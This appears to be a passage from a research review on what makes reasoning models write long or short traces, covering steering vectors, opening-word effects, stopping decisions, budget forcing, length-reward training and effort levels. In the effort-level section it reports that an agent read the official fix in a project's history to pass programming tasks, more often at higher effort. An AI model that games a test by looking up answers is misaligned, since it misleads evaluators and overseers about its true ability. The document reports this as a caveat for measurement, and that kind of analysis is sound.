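Vitenko's experiments show that a model can check its work without using the words that usually signal doubt. He blocked the English words that usually open a paragraph of doubt. On one geometry problem, the model then showed no detectable doubt but continued to check its answer in Chinese. With VERS, one check also remained on that problem, without any of the usual words. A feature tied to those words would miss the checking in both cases.

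A fair test would vary the wording and the reasoning separately. Researchers could insert "Wait" and similar phrases into prose that involves no reasoning, then rewrite real checks without those phrases. A feature that represents checking should be inactive on the altered prose and active on the rewritten checks. The same test would be useful for SEAL's reflection vector and any other direction that depends on the wording of a trace.

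### What transfer between tasks would have to show

Azizi and colleagues think verbosity corresponds to largely the same activation direction across tasks. Their steering vectors from GSM8K and MATH-500 had a cosine similarity of 0.92, and each shortened traces on the other dataset. On MATH-500, the GSM8K vector shortened the Qwen model's traces to 1,631 tokens, compared with 1,543 for the MATH-500 vector. On GSM8K, the MATH-500 vector shortened them to 611 tokens, compared with 536 for the GSM8K vector. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points in both cases.

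This is good evidence that the vector does not depend on one set of questions. It also counts somewhat against the familiarity account, under which a vector from one kind of problem should work poorly on another. However, both datasets contain common types of mathematics problem that the models have probably seen often. GPT-4o also wrote the concise traces for both datasets, under the same instructions. If each vector is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part specific to its dataset, a cosine of 0.92 means the shared part is about 3.4 times as long as the specific part. The cosine would be the same whether the shared part represented brevity or GPT-4o's style.

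A stronger test would use tasks with little in common, such as law, programming and planning, and have a different author write the concise traces for each. If one vector works across tasks, the vector from one task should save almost as many tokens on a second task as the second task's own vector does, at equal accuracy. The programming benchmark in the ACL version adds some of this variety, but good results on five benchmarks would not by themselves show that one vector works on all of them.

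Researchers could also test whether vectors from different methods measure a single quantity. They could build the ASC, SEAL, termination and VERS vectors in one model at one layer, then remove from each the part that lies along one of the others. If the vectors all measure the same quantity, what remains should hardly affect length. The results so far make this doubtful, since VERS and Vitenko's ordinary difference vector reduced expressions of doubt equally but had very different effects on length. Several directions may shorten traces, one by making the model check less, another by making it answer sooner, and a third by making it write fewer words per step.

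Even a direction that passed both tests might only control how much a model writes. To control verbosity in the stricter sense, it would have to reduce the tokens spent per unit of work without removing steps that hard problems need, which VERS fails to do. The direction would also have to account for why some models write two or three times as much as others of similar ability. Researchers could check this by using Vitenko's maps between models to put several models' activations into a common space, giving all the models the same questions, and seeing whether the more verbose ones lie further along the direction.

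## Tracing length to single tokens and the decision to stop

Steering affects every token a model writes, but changing one token can alter the length of a trace just as much. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, compared the 100 shortest and 100 longest responses of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to the MATH-500 questions. The shortest averaged about 260 tokens and typically opened with "To" or "First". The longest averaged about 24,400 tokens and typically opened with "Okay" or "Alright".

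Models might start with "To" mostly when a question is easy, so Lin and colleagues tested the word's effect by making every trace start with it. Across four benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model then used 5.4 times fewer tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model 3.3 times fewer. But on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, the models kept only 60% and 68% of their usual accuracy, respectively. The first word therefore affects length, and much of the text lost by starting with "To" is useful.

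### Two styles of solution in the training data

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trace the two openings to training. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on solutions from both DeepSeek-V3, which works straight through a problem, and DeepSeek-R1, which checks and backtracks. If nothing in a question explains its solution's style, a model may learn to choose the style from irrelevant details.

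They tested this idea on a similar choice, between solving elementary-school problems in prose and in Python code. The model became increasingly confident in one kind of solution for each question when each training problem came with only one kind, but its choices stayed balanced when each problem came with both.

The distilled models chose badly between short and long reasoning. On sums in unfamiliar number bases, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, they mostly wrote short, direct traces, although forcing them to start with "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, they mostly wrote longer traces, although starting with "To" gave better answers. This fits the familiarity account better than the task account, because the style of reasoning did not match how much reasoning the questions needed.

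### How much the first word changes

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied how one word can have such a lasting effect. They used three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and forced each to answer the same questions with each of the four openings. The table shows average trace length in tokens, with accuracy in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K, "Okay" or "Alright" | GSM8K, "To" or "First" | MATH-500, "Okay" or "Alright" | MATH-500, "To" or "First" |
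|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,659 (88.5%) | 168 (82.8%) | 3,553 (78.0%) | 404 (66.5%) |
| Qwen-7B | 1,189 (95.0%) | 170 (92.0%) | 3,010 (88.3%) | 383 (75.8%) |
| Llama-8B | 1,554 (88.5%) | 158 (71.3%) | 3,303 (81.7%) | 387 (58.6%) |

The first word changed trace length by a factor of 7 to 10 on the same questions, while moving from GSM8K to the harder MATH-500 changed it by a factor of only 2.1 to 2.5. The word's effect is probably a little larger than measured, because the researchers stopped traces at 8,192 tokens.

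The accuracy results show that the task matters too. The short openings lowered accuracy by 3 to 17 percentage points on GSM8K and by 12 to 23 points on MATH-500. The short traces were enough for most questions, but too short for a substantial share of the harder ones.

### Changing the word after 200 tokens

The simplest explanation is that "Okay" leads to a chatty second sentence, which leads to a chatty third, and so on. If so, the word should stop mattering once the next few sentences are written. To test this, Liu and colleagues took the first 200 tokens of a trace, replaced only the first, and let the model continue.

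The opening word still affected how much the models wrote. On GSM8K, Qwen-1.5B normally wrote another 1,461 tokens after an opening of this kind. When "To" replaced "Okay" or "Alright", it wrote 419, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%. The same change cut the remaining length from 1,019 tokens to 483 for Qwen-7B and from 1,348 to 683 for Llama-8B.

Replacements after 50 tokens make it possible to compare the effect of the word with that of the text that follows it. These are the remaining tokens for Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500, averaged over the two words of each kind:

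| First word | Next 49 tokens from an "Okay" or "Alright" trace | Next 49 tokens from a "To" or "First" trace |
|---|---|---|
| "Okay" or "Alright" | 3,503 (78.0%) | 2,800 (77.5%) |
| "To" or "First" | 1,620 (74.8%) | 354 (66.5%) |

A trace's first word and the 49 tokens after it both affect its length, but the first word has the larger effect. Putting "Okay" or "Alright" in front of a trace that had begun in the direct style also raised accuracy by 11 points, so the longer continuation helped.

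The opposite replacement made traces longer, and accuracy fell only a little when traces got shorter. The odd wording of the edited openings ("First, so I need to figure out...") might confuse a model into stopping early, but that would not explain either result. The effect also depends on the task. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, replacing a long-trace word after 200 tokens shortened the rest of the trace by only 5% to 13%.

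### Finding the positions where the word matters

The model can use the first word at every later point in the trace, so Liu and colleagues looked for where that word affects its predictions. They gave the model the same text with two different first words, "First" and "Okay", and compared the next-token probabilities at every position.

Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average KL divergence of the two sets of probabilities from their midpoint. Suppose the next word is either "Wait" or "So", and "Wait" has a 50% chance after one opening word and a 10% chance after the other. The divergence is then about 0.10 (using natural logarithms). If the probabilities are the same after both opening words, the divergence is zero.

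Divergence was close to zero at most positions, and the most sensitive 10% accounted for 69% to 82% of the total. These sensitive positions were more common early in the trace but also occurred much later. The model's attention heads tended to give more weight to the first word at these positions. The correlation between divergence and this attention was modest, at 0.32 to 0.40, and fell only slightly after adjusting for position.

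### Blocking attention to the first word

To test whether the model uses what it reads there, Liu and colleagues prevented every attention head from attending to the first word at each position where the divergence exceeded a threshold. This closed 51% to 96% of the gap in length between "First" and "Okay" traces across the three models and two mathematics benchmarks.

On a question asking for the age of a boy's sister, Qwen-7B normally wrote 125 tokens after "First" and 1,030 after "Okay", where it checked the answer by several methods. With blocking, it wrote 178 tokens after "First" and 168 after "Okay". All four answers were correct.

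A control blocked attention at every third position, regardless of sensitivity. It closed less of the gap on both benchmarks, even though it affected 33% of positions, compared with at most 23% for the targeted version. The effect therefore depends on where attention is blocked and cannot be explained by general interference with attention. On HumanEval, however, the control did better than the targeted version for two of the three models.

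Some of the gap remained even on the mathematics benchmarks. Blocking removes only the first word's direct influence, and the word can still affect the model through the activations of the tokens in between.

### Borrowing predictions from the other opening

In the last experiment, the software kept the first word and the attention unchanged, but at the sensitive positions it drew the next token from the probabilities the model would have had with the other opening. Traces that started with "First" became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long when these tokens were drawn from the "Okay" probabilities, and traces that started with "Okay" became 53% to 90% shorter when they were drawn from the "First" probabilities.

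We would expect borrowing to work, since the researchers chose the positions where the two openings disagree most. The small number of positions needed is more informative. In one case, Llama-8B borrowed at only 0.8% of positions on the MATH questions. The length of a trace can therefore depend on a few choices, such as whether to check a result or move on, and the first word shifts the odds at each of them.

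All three models learned from DeepSeek-R1, probably from the same mixture of two styles. "Okay" may work as a switch only because it marked one of those styles in training. A model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning might have a different switch or none.

### How chance choices can produce a stable average

The same models tend to be the most verbose on different benchmarks, even though one randomly drawn word can change a trace's length nearly tenfold. This is possible because a model's average length can be stable while its individual traces vary widely. Given the MATH-500 lengths for Qwen-1.5B, a model that started with a word that leads to long traces 90% of the time would average about 3,240 tokens. One that did so half the time would average about 1,980, even if both wrote equally long traces after any given word.

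On this view, a model's verbosity is partly the probability it gives to certain choices. Those probabilities belong to the model, as the internal account requires, but they do not determine the length of any one trace. The task account cannot explain why traces that open differently on the same question differ in length, but it helps explain why traces with the same kind of opening are more than twice as long on the harder benchmark.

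Random sampling of the first word may also explain some of the variation in length between repeated runs that a probe on the prompt cannot predict.

### Confident paths that ordinary sampling misses

The end of a trace also depends on sampling a single token, the end-of-thinking token. Huang and colleagues argue that reasoning models have an implicit ability to stop at the right time, and that ordinary sampling hides this ability by following one path without comparing it with others.

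Their search method keeps several partial traces, for example four. It extends each with its eight most probable next tokens, then keeps the four extended traces whose tokens have the highest average log-probability. The search accepts a trace as soon as the end-of-thinking token appears among the eight candidates. With a wide enough search, that token consistently ranked first when it appeared. When the search instead kept the traces whose *latest* token was most probable, the end-of-thinking token ranked lower.

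Results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 100 MATH-500 problems show what this does to accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy | Response length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 3,419 |
| Search by latest token | 79% | 2,129 |
| Search by latest token, ending only if the end-of-thinking token is in the top half | 89% | 2,609 |
| Search by average over the whole trace | 92% | 2,609 |

The last two rows differ by three problems, which could easily be chance. The search also favours short traces because it takes the first one to finish, and lengths vary so much between runs that this one will usually be short, whether or not the model can detect when to stop. But stopping early for no good reason should reduce accuracy, as it did in the second row, and the full method did not reduce it.

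Beam search, a standard method that also keeps the most probable partial texts, left R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's responses at 4,472 tokens, while the new method cut them to 2,972. Beam search often discards a trace that could have ended because a competing trace has a slightly higher score. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from accepting the end-of-thinking token when it appears, while following confident paths keeps the answers correct.

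*SyncThink* (2026) uses the same token more simply. It follows one ordinary trace and ends it when the end-of-thinking token ranks high enough. The threshold becomes easier to meet as the trace grows.

### Training on the traces the search finds

Searching is expensive, so Huang and colleagues used a version of the method, called SAGE, to train models that then run normally. SAGE extends traces by whole steps instead of single tokens. In ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, a model writes several responses to each question and training favours the correct ones. SAGE-RL takes two of the eight responses from the search and leaves the reward unchanged, with no bonus for being short. The table shows accuracy and response length:

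| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Ordinary training | SAGE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 91.6%, 3,871 | 92.0%, 3,219 | 93.0%, 2,141 |
| | AIME 2025 | 37.1%, 12,540 | 38.4%, 10,123 | 38.0%, 6,583 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 94.4%, 5,640 | 93.6%, 4,470 | 95.0%, 3,015 |
| | AIME 2025 | 67.3%, 18,342 | 66.6%, 13,981 | 66.6%, 10,052 |

Ordinary training also shortened responses, probably because it limited them to about 8,000 tokens and a response cut off at the limit gets no reward. SAGE-RL had the same limit, so comparing the last two columns is a fairer way to measure what the search added. SAGE-RL's responses were 28% to 35% shorter than those from ordinary training, with accuracy within 1.4 points.

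This is good evidence that the model sets the length of its thinking, because after training the models solved the same problems about as well with roughly half as many tokens. But they still wrote more than three times as much on AIME as on the easier MATH-500, so length still depended on difficulty.

### Confidence and repeated answers

A model may also keep going because it is unsure of an answer it has already reached. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) counted how often three 32-billion-parameter models proposed an answer and could have stopped. The models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average, but about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer.

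To find a vector for confidence, researchers interrupted reasoning traces after a proposal and had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ones. Adding this vector at a proposal made words such as "Wait" and "But" less likely to follow, and subtracting it made them more likely. The confidence vector worked about as well as one built directly from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones.

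But the two vectors were almost perpendicular, and the second hardly changed the confidence ratings. So at least two different directions can make a model settle on its answer, which is evidence against a single internal setting for length.

Adding the confidence vector from an intermediate proposal onwards shortened the rest of the response by about 1,300 tokens on average, while subtracting it lengthened the rest by about 2,500. In practice nobody knows in advance where the proposals will be, so the researchers also tried steering weakly from the first token. This made responses 8.4% to 20.0% shorter and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points.

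The losses were larger on some of the harder benchmarks. Olmo 3's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, or six more wrong answers in 120 runs. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early steering makes the model overconfident at steps where backtracking would have helped. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of Olmo's loss but reduced its saving from 15.2% to 7.1%. With the same delay, the distilled model's AIME score fell further, from 60.8% to 58.3%.

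Traces also continue for reasons other than low confidence. In two of the models, activations further along the confidence direction correlated with a greater tendency to settle on an answer, even without steering. The distilled model showed no such correlation. Some traces also ended with the model settling for an answer because it had already worked on the problem for so long.

### Quantized models that abandon correct answers

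Damaging a model's weights is another way to separate its ability to stop from its ability to solve a problem. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) stored the weights of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with 3 bits each. With one method of rounding, its average trace on MATH-500 grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%. In 139 of its 265 errors, the model had reached the correct answer but did not settle on it, compared with 19 such errors for the original model.

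When the original and rounded models read the same text, their predictions differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and at points where the original model was already uncertain. They differed least at mathematical symbols and formatting. As with the first word, a small disturbance had its effect at a few points where the next token was uncertain.

Lotfi and colleagues then lowered the logits of 50 hesitation words by a fixed amount. This shortened traces by 12% to 23% on average, and accuracy stayed the same or improved in most cases. Lowering 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Lowering the 50 tokens on which the two versions agreed most made traces up to 41% longer, so the reduction in length depended on which words they chose.

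### Pruned models that cannot finish

Pruning saves computation by setting some of a model's weights to zero. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested pruned models on difficult MATH-500 problems that the intact models had solved. When the share of weights set to zero in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 50% to 60%, unfinished runs rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while runs that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

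Raising the token limit from 16,384 to 65,536 allowed many more runs to finish at 50% pruning, but almost none of the extra answers were right. At 60% pruning, however, 41% of the 7-billion-parameter model's unfinished MATH-500 traces already contained the correct answer, typically within the first 2,100 tokens. If that share also holds for the problems the unpruned model had solved, better decisions about when to stop could recover about 7 of the 22 points lost on them. This estimate is optimistic because the model would have to make those decisions without an answer key.

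The models could still recognize a finished trace. When they read a correct trace by the intact model, they gave the end-of-thinking token a probability of 92% at the point where that model had stopped. At 70% pruning the probability was only 4%, so heavier pruning impairs this ability too.

At 60%, the damaged models' own traces seldom reached a good place to stop. On AIME problems, a paragraph that repeated earlier text led to another repetition 33% of the time, compared with 3% for the intact model. The problems were the same, so the task cannot explain the extra length. The damage also doesn't look like a general increase in verbosity, because the models could still detect a good place to stop but got stuck before reaching one.

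Nguyen and colleagues built a steering vector from pairs of continuations in which one ended and the other ran to the length limit. At 60% pruning, steering raised the average accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on three benchmarks from 44.0% to 47.1%, compared with 71.9% for the intact model. Retraining helped more, raising accuracy on programming problems from 37.6% to 51.8%, while steering raised it to 42.9%. Much of the accuracy lost at this level of pruning therefore came from damage that better stopping could not repair.

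## Setting length by training, budgets and effort levels

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which customers of commercial models don't have. These customers can ask for a shorter trace, cap the number of tokens or choose an effort level. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it to write less, as with SAGE. All these controls can change the length of the trace on the same problem, so they provide evidence about where verbosity comes from.

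### Capping a trace or adding "Wait"

Budget forcing controls length while the model is writing. To shorten a trace, software inserts the end-of-thinking token at a set limit, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model answers from the reasoning it has written so far. To lengthen one, the software blocks the end-of-thinking token and adds "Wait". In an example from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a model counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after "Wait" and found three.

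That model, s1-32B, is a Qwen model that they fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with traces from a Gemini model. Adding "Wait" raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, which is only two more correct answers out of 30. When they blocked the end-of-thinking token twice, "Wait" gave 53.3% and "Hmm" gave 50%, a difference of one problem. The gains levelled off after six blocks, and blocking too often could send the model into a loop.

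*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that s1's performance rose after the fourth "Wait" and fell after the fifth. It attributes most or all of the link between length and accuracy to caps on thinking length. On this view, low caps reduce accuracy by cutting off reasoning the model needs, and text added after the model would have stopped does little to raise it.

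Asking for a length in the prompt worked much less well than enforcing one. When Muennighoff and colleagues stated a maximum number of tokens, s1-32B stayed within it in two of five settings. When they limited the number of steps, the model wrote longer steps the lower the limit was, and the total number of tokens hardly changed.

The effect of a cap also depends heavily on whether the software forces an answer. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B about 4,000 tokens for each question. On GPQA-Diamond, 96% of its runs reached that limit unfinished. Closing the trace and prompting for an answer raised accuracy by 56 percentage points there, compared with 9 points on AIME. Most of the apparent loss in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond's science questions therefore came from missing answers, while AIME's competition problems needed more reasoning.

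### Training a model to hit a requested length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to follow the instruction "Think for *N* tokens", with *N* between 100 and 4,000. Reinforcement learning used this reward:

*r = c − α|N − n|*

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the number of tokens written, and *α* is 0.0003. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. A correct answer more than 3,333 tokens off target gets a lower reward than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length.

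A second version, L1-Max, treats *N* as a limit:

*r = c × clip(α(N − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)*

"Clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. With the same *α*, a correct answer scores 0.5 at the limit, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens under and 0.2 if it is 1,000 over. A wrong answer scores 0 however short it is.

The average length was within about 3% of the requested length on mathematics benchmarks, but missed it by 20% to 40% on other kinds of task. Because these are errors in the average, traces that are too long can offset traces that are too short, and individual traces may miss by more.

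At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than budget forcing applied to the model L1 was built from. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute this partly to budget forcing interrupting the reasoning, whereas L1 learned to fit its reasoning to the limit. L1's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of length, and words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as common in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones. The same model can thus write very different amounts on the same problem, as the internal account predicts, but the extra tokens still make it more likely to be right.

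Naver, a South Korean company, trained its own model with both L1 rewards. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), it used the exact-length reward for about 300 steps, then the maximum-length reward for about 100. The training used five length limits, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### From token limits to effort levels

Most users now choose a named effort level instead of a number of tokens. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 models have five or six levels each. The standard reward depends only on the final answer and its format, so it gives a model no reason to treat "low" and "high" differently. Developers have to link the labels to length themselves. They can adapt L1's method by putting the label in the prompt and penalising length more heavily when the label is "low", or they can fine-tune on short traces labelled "low"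 and long ones labelled "high".

*CaveBench* (2026), a physical reasoning benchmark from November 2026, gives results by effort level for two recent models. They answered 200 questions, each requiring a correct sequence of six events:

| Model | Effort | Reasoning tokens | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 472 | 59.5% |
| | Medium | 1,218 | 67.0% |
| | High | 3,287 | 73.0% |
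| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 1,786 | 14.0% |
| | Medium | 5,280 | 20.5% |
| | High | 5,773 | 6.0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol gained about 10 percentage points per 1,000 extra tokens from low to medium effort, and about 3 from medium to high. With 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of about six or seven points, so the overall gain from low to high is more certain than the gain from either increase alone.

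Gemini used only 9% more tokens at high effort than at medium, but its fully correct answers fell from 41 to 12. The drop is too large to be chance, and the small increase in length is unlikely to explain it. The effort setting apparently changed something else about how the model worked, or caused some other failure. *The Reasoning Tax* also reports lower accuracy at maximum effort, for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond and for GPT-5.2 on a programming benchmark.

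Effort labels mean different things in different models. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), average reasoning length never fell as effort rose, but the models' highest averages ranged from 1,076 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7,611 for GPT-5.2. The second-highest was 2,613, so GPT-5.2 accounts for much of that range. Still, reasoning length can differ several-fold between two models set to maximum effort on the same task, which suggests that the labels adjust each model's own usual length.

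### What higher effort pays for

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort levels in eight models on mathematics, science, programming and computer-terminal tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, although the extra effort brought no additional success. They describe effort as acting like a fixed multiplier on computation. A model that adjusted its work to the task would have used little extra computation on problems it could already solve at low effort.

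In agents, some of the cost comes from taking more actions. On one set of programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at its highest level, and the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Turning reasoning off could also be expensive. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, and made 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

Higher effort also changed how the agents worked. On the original version of the programming benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix in the project's history on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest effort fell from 77% to 59%. So part of an apparent gain from more reasoning can come from looking up the answer.

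More effort did not always solve more tasks. When effort rose from high to extra high on the terminal benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks it had failed before and failed eight it had solved. Each agent ran each task only once per level, and the researchers found that such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The losses therefore do not show that extra effort makes particular tasks harder.

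### Training recipes that change length

*Ministral 3* describes an experiment on Mistral's conversational model rather than its reasoning model. To get longer working, the developers tried different proportions of long traces in the training data. In one example, the resulting model worked out which number bases satisfy a divisibility condition, then wrote "Wait, but let's check another way" and started on a second method.

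The model's benchmark scores had also improved, so at least some of the extra length was useful. The report gives no token counts for the different proportions, so readers cannot tell at what length more thinking stopped helping.

The way a model learns from its examples also affects the length of its responses. Ordinary fine-tuning made Mistral's 3-billion-parameter reasoning model repetitive and too verbose, and some of its responses never ended. The developers then trained it to match a larger model's probabilities for each next token, which reduced the verbosity. The work the problems required doesn't easily explain this reduction, because the developers changed how the model learned, not the problems.

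Fine-tuning can also remove most of the variation in length between problems, as it did for the small map-reading model in *m2sv*. Training on about 4,400 correct traces by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its accuracy from 34.3% to 39.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 43.9%. The model's traces also became much shorter.

The original model's long traces apparently helped little, since guessing would score about 31%. The new, uniform length may come from the examples. In the example the paper prints, Gemini describes the photograph, evaluates each direction in turn and then concludes. This routine would take about as long on easy items as on hard ones. The fine-tuned model also scored far below the 72% that attentive people averaged, so its traces may have been too short for the hard items.

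### A training cap that becomes a habit

A developer can shorten traces without intending to, because reinforcement learning usually limits response length to save computation and gives unfinished responses no reward. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested whether models keep to such a limit after training, when they are allowed more tokens. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 27,300 tokens on AIME before training, 6,200 after training with an 8,000-token limit and 5,000 after training with a 4,000-token limit.

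The table shows how its accuracy on AIME depended on the training and on the limit during the test:

| Training | Accuracy with 8,000 tokens | Accuracy with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with an 8,000-token limit | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Fine-tuning on its own traces that ended naturally within 4,000 tokens | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on traces cut at 4,000 tokens, with a forced answer | 18.5% | 40.4% |

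A developer who tested only at 8,000 tokens would see a gain of 41 points and miss a loss of 22 points at 64,000. The last two rows help explain the loss. Both sets of training traces were short and led to correct answers, but only the artificially cut ones taught the model to leave out useful reasoning, so short examples are not harmful in themselves.

When the researchers added "Wait" up to four times to make the model trained with a 4,000-token limit keep reasoning, it wrote about 2,600 more tokens but did not regain any accuracy on AIME. Training had therefore changed how the model reasoned as well as when it stopped.

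The loss was much smaller on some other tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, the model trained with the 8,000-token limit wrote 4,560 tokens, compared with the original model's 11,150, and was only 2.2 points less accurate. On LiveCodeBench it wrote 8,310 instead of 38,320 and lost 1 point, but that comparison favors the trained model, because the original failed to finish 45% of its runs even with 64,000 tokens.

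This is some of the best evidence that both accounts are partly right. The training limit set the model's usual length, even on kinds of problem that were not in the training data. The loss of accuracy depended on the task, and competition mathematics needed many of the tokens that the limit removed.

### Teaching a model to count its own words

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, propose that models follow length instructions badly because they have a poor internal representation of length. Their method concerns the number of words in ordinary answers, not reasoning traces. It combines two kinds of training. The first rewards the model for matching a requested length:

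*R = max(0, 1 − |L − C| ÷ C)*

*L* is the number of words written and *C* the number requested. An answer of 80 or 120 words to a request for 100 scores 0.8. In the second kind of training, the model is given its own answers and learns to state how many words each one contains. The weight on this counting task starts low and falls to zero by the end of training.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the average deviation from the requested length fell from 31% to 17% with the length reward alone, and to 11% with both the reward and counting practice. Counting practice alone barely changed how well models followed length instructions, but it made later training with the length reward more effective. Knowing the length of a text and controlling it therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

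Probes could predict an answer's final length from activations at its first word, and did so best after LARFT. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as better planning. But as with counting tasks, the probes may only be detecting the length given in the prompt. That number predicts the final length better when the model follows it more closely. A test with no length in the prompt would rule this out.

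### Using steering to write the training data

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *S3-CoT*, use steering during training so that the finished model doesn't need it. They give a model each question twice, once asking for long reasoning and once for short, and average the difference in activations to get the steering vector. As in ASC, this keeps difficulty out of the vector, although the wording of the two requests can still affect it.

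The researchers steer the model at several strengths so that it writes shorter versions of its own traces. They keep the traces with the right answer and fine-tune the model on them, starting with traces at least 90% as long as the originals and gradually adding shorter ones. Training only on the shortest traces made the model much less accurate.

The method can also work without an answer key, by keeping a question only if all the versions of its trace give the same answer. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 5,655 of 6,838 questions passed this filter, and all but seven of their answers were correct. For a weaker Llama model, only 517 questions passed.

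The table compares methods on the DeepSeek model, with results averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. LASER-DE and ShorterBetter use reinforcement learning with rewards that favour shorter responses.

| Method | Response tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 6,564 | 81.9% |
| Prompt asking for concise reasoning | 5,251 | 76.5% |
| S3-CoT | 5,487 | 81.3% |
| LASER-DE | 2,880 | 80.9% |
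| ShorterBetter | 1,760 | 64.0% |

S3-CoT saved about as many tokens as the prompt did and kept accuracy much better. LASER-DE saved over three times as many tokens as S3-CoT, with only slightly lower accuracy. Du and colleagues suspect that the reinforcement learning methods benefited from training on problems similar to the test questions. On medical questions, where such overlap is less likely, the gap was smaller. S3-CoT used 1,427 tokens and LASER-DE used 1,164, with similar accuracy. S3-CoT also needed only two A100 processors for training, whereas the reinforcement learning methods typically need eight of the faster H100s.

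### Comparing the controls

| Control | Access needed | Precision | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text input | Low | Almost none | The model ignores the limit or skips necessary steps |
| Cap with a forced answer | Control over text generation | Exact upper limit | Almost none | The cap interrupts useful reasoning |
| Training | Weights and suitable data | About 3% average error for L1 on familiar tasks | A large cost once, then none per query | The model can no longer use a larger budget |
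| Effort level | A developer's setting | Levels are ordered but differ between models | Extra tokens on every query | Easy queries cost too much |
| Steering | Activations | Adjustable, but each model needs its own tuning | Building and testing a vector | Accuracy falls on hard problems, or the model loops |

Many customers of commercial models can control thinking length only through the prompt, the effort level and a plain token cap. A plain cap may cut the model off before it answers, so it is better for stopping endless runs than for saving tokens on ordinary ones.

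### A choice for many easy queries and a few hard ones

Suppose an operator receives 9,000 easy queries and 1,000 hard ones a day. At low effort, the model uses 500 tokens per query and correctly answers 98% of the easy queries and 30% of the hard ones. At high effort, it uses 3,500 tokens per query and correctly answers 98% of the easy queries and 70% of the hard ones, including every query it gets right at low effort. These numbers are invented, but the sevenfold difference in length is about the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's on *CaveBench*.

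The operator could use one level for everything, guess which queries are hard, or start at low effort and retry at high effort when an answer fails a check:

| Policy | Tokens per day | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort for everything | 5.0 million | 9,120 |
| High effort for everything | 35.0 million | 9,520 |
| High effort for queries that look hard | 9.8 million | 9,400 |
| Low effort, then high after a failed check (perfect check) | 8.1 million | 9,520 |
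| Low effort, then high after a failed check (imperfect check) | 10.7 million | 9,440 |

The third policy assumes that the operator recognises 70% of the hard queries and mistakes 10% of the easy ones for hard. The imperfect check detects 80% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones.

Retrying after a failed check is the best choice here, even with the imperfect check. It gives 320 more correct answers than low effort alone, for less than a third of the tokens that high effort would use. If *l* and *h* are the tokens used at low and high effort and *f* is the share of queries retried, this policy uses fewer tokens than high effort for everything whenever

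*l + fh < h*, or *f < 1 − l/h*

With these numbers, it saves tokens unless the operator has to retry more than 86% of queries.

Sun and colleagues tested this kind of policy on real tasks, starting at the lowest effort level and switching to the highest if a check failed. For every model and benchmark, the policy succeeded at least as often as always using the highest level, and it cost less for most of the commercial models. Some of that success comes from the second attempt itself rather than the higher effort. Models could not reliably choose the right level from the task description alone.

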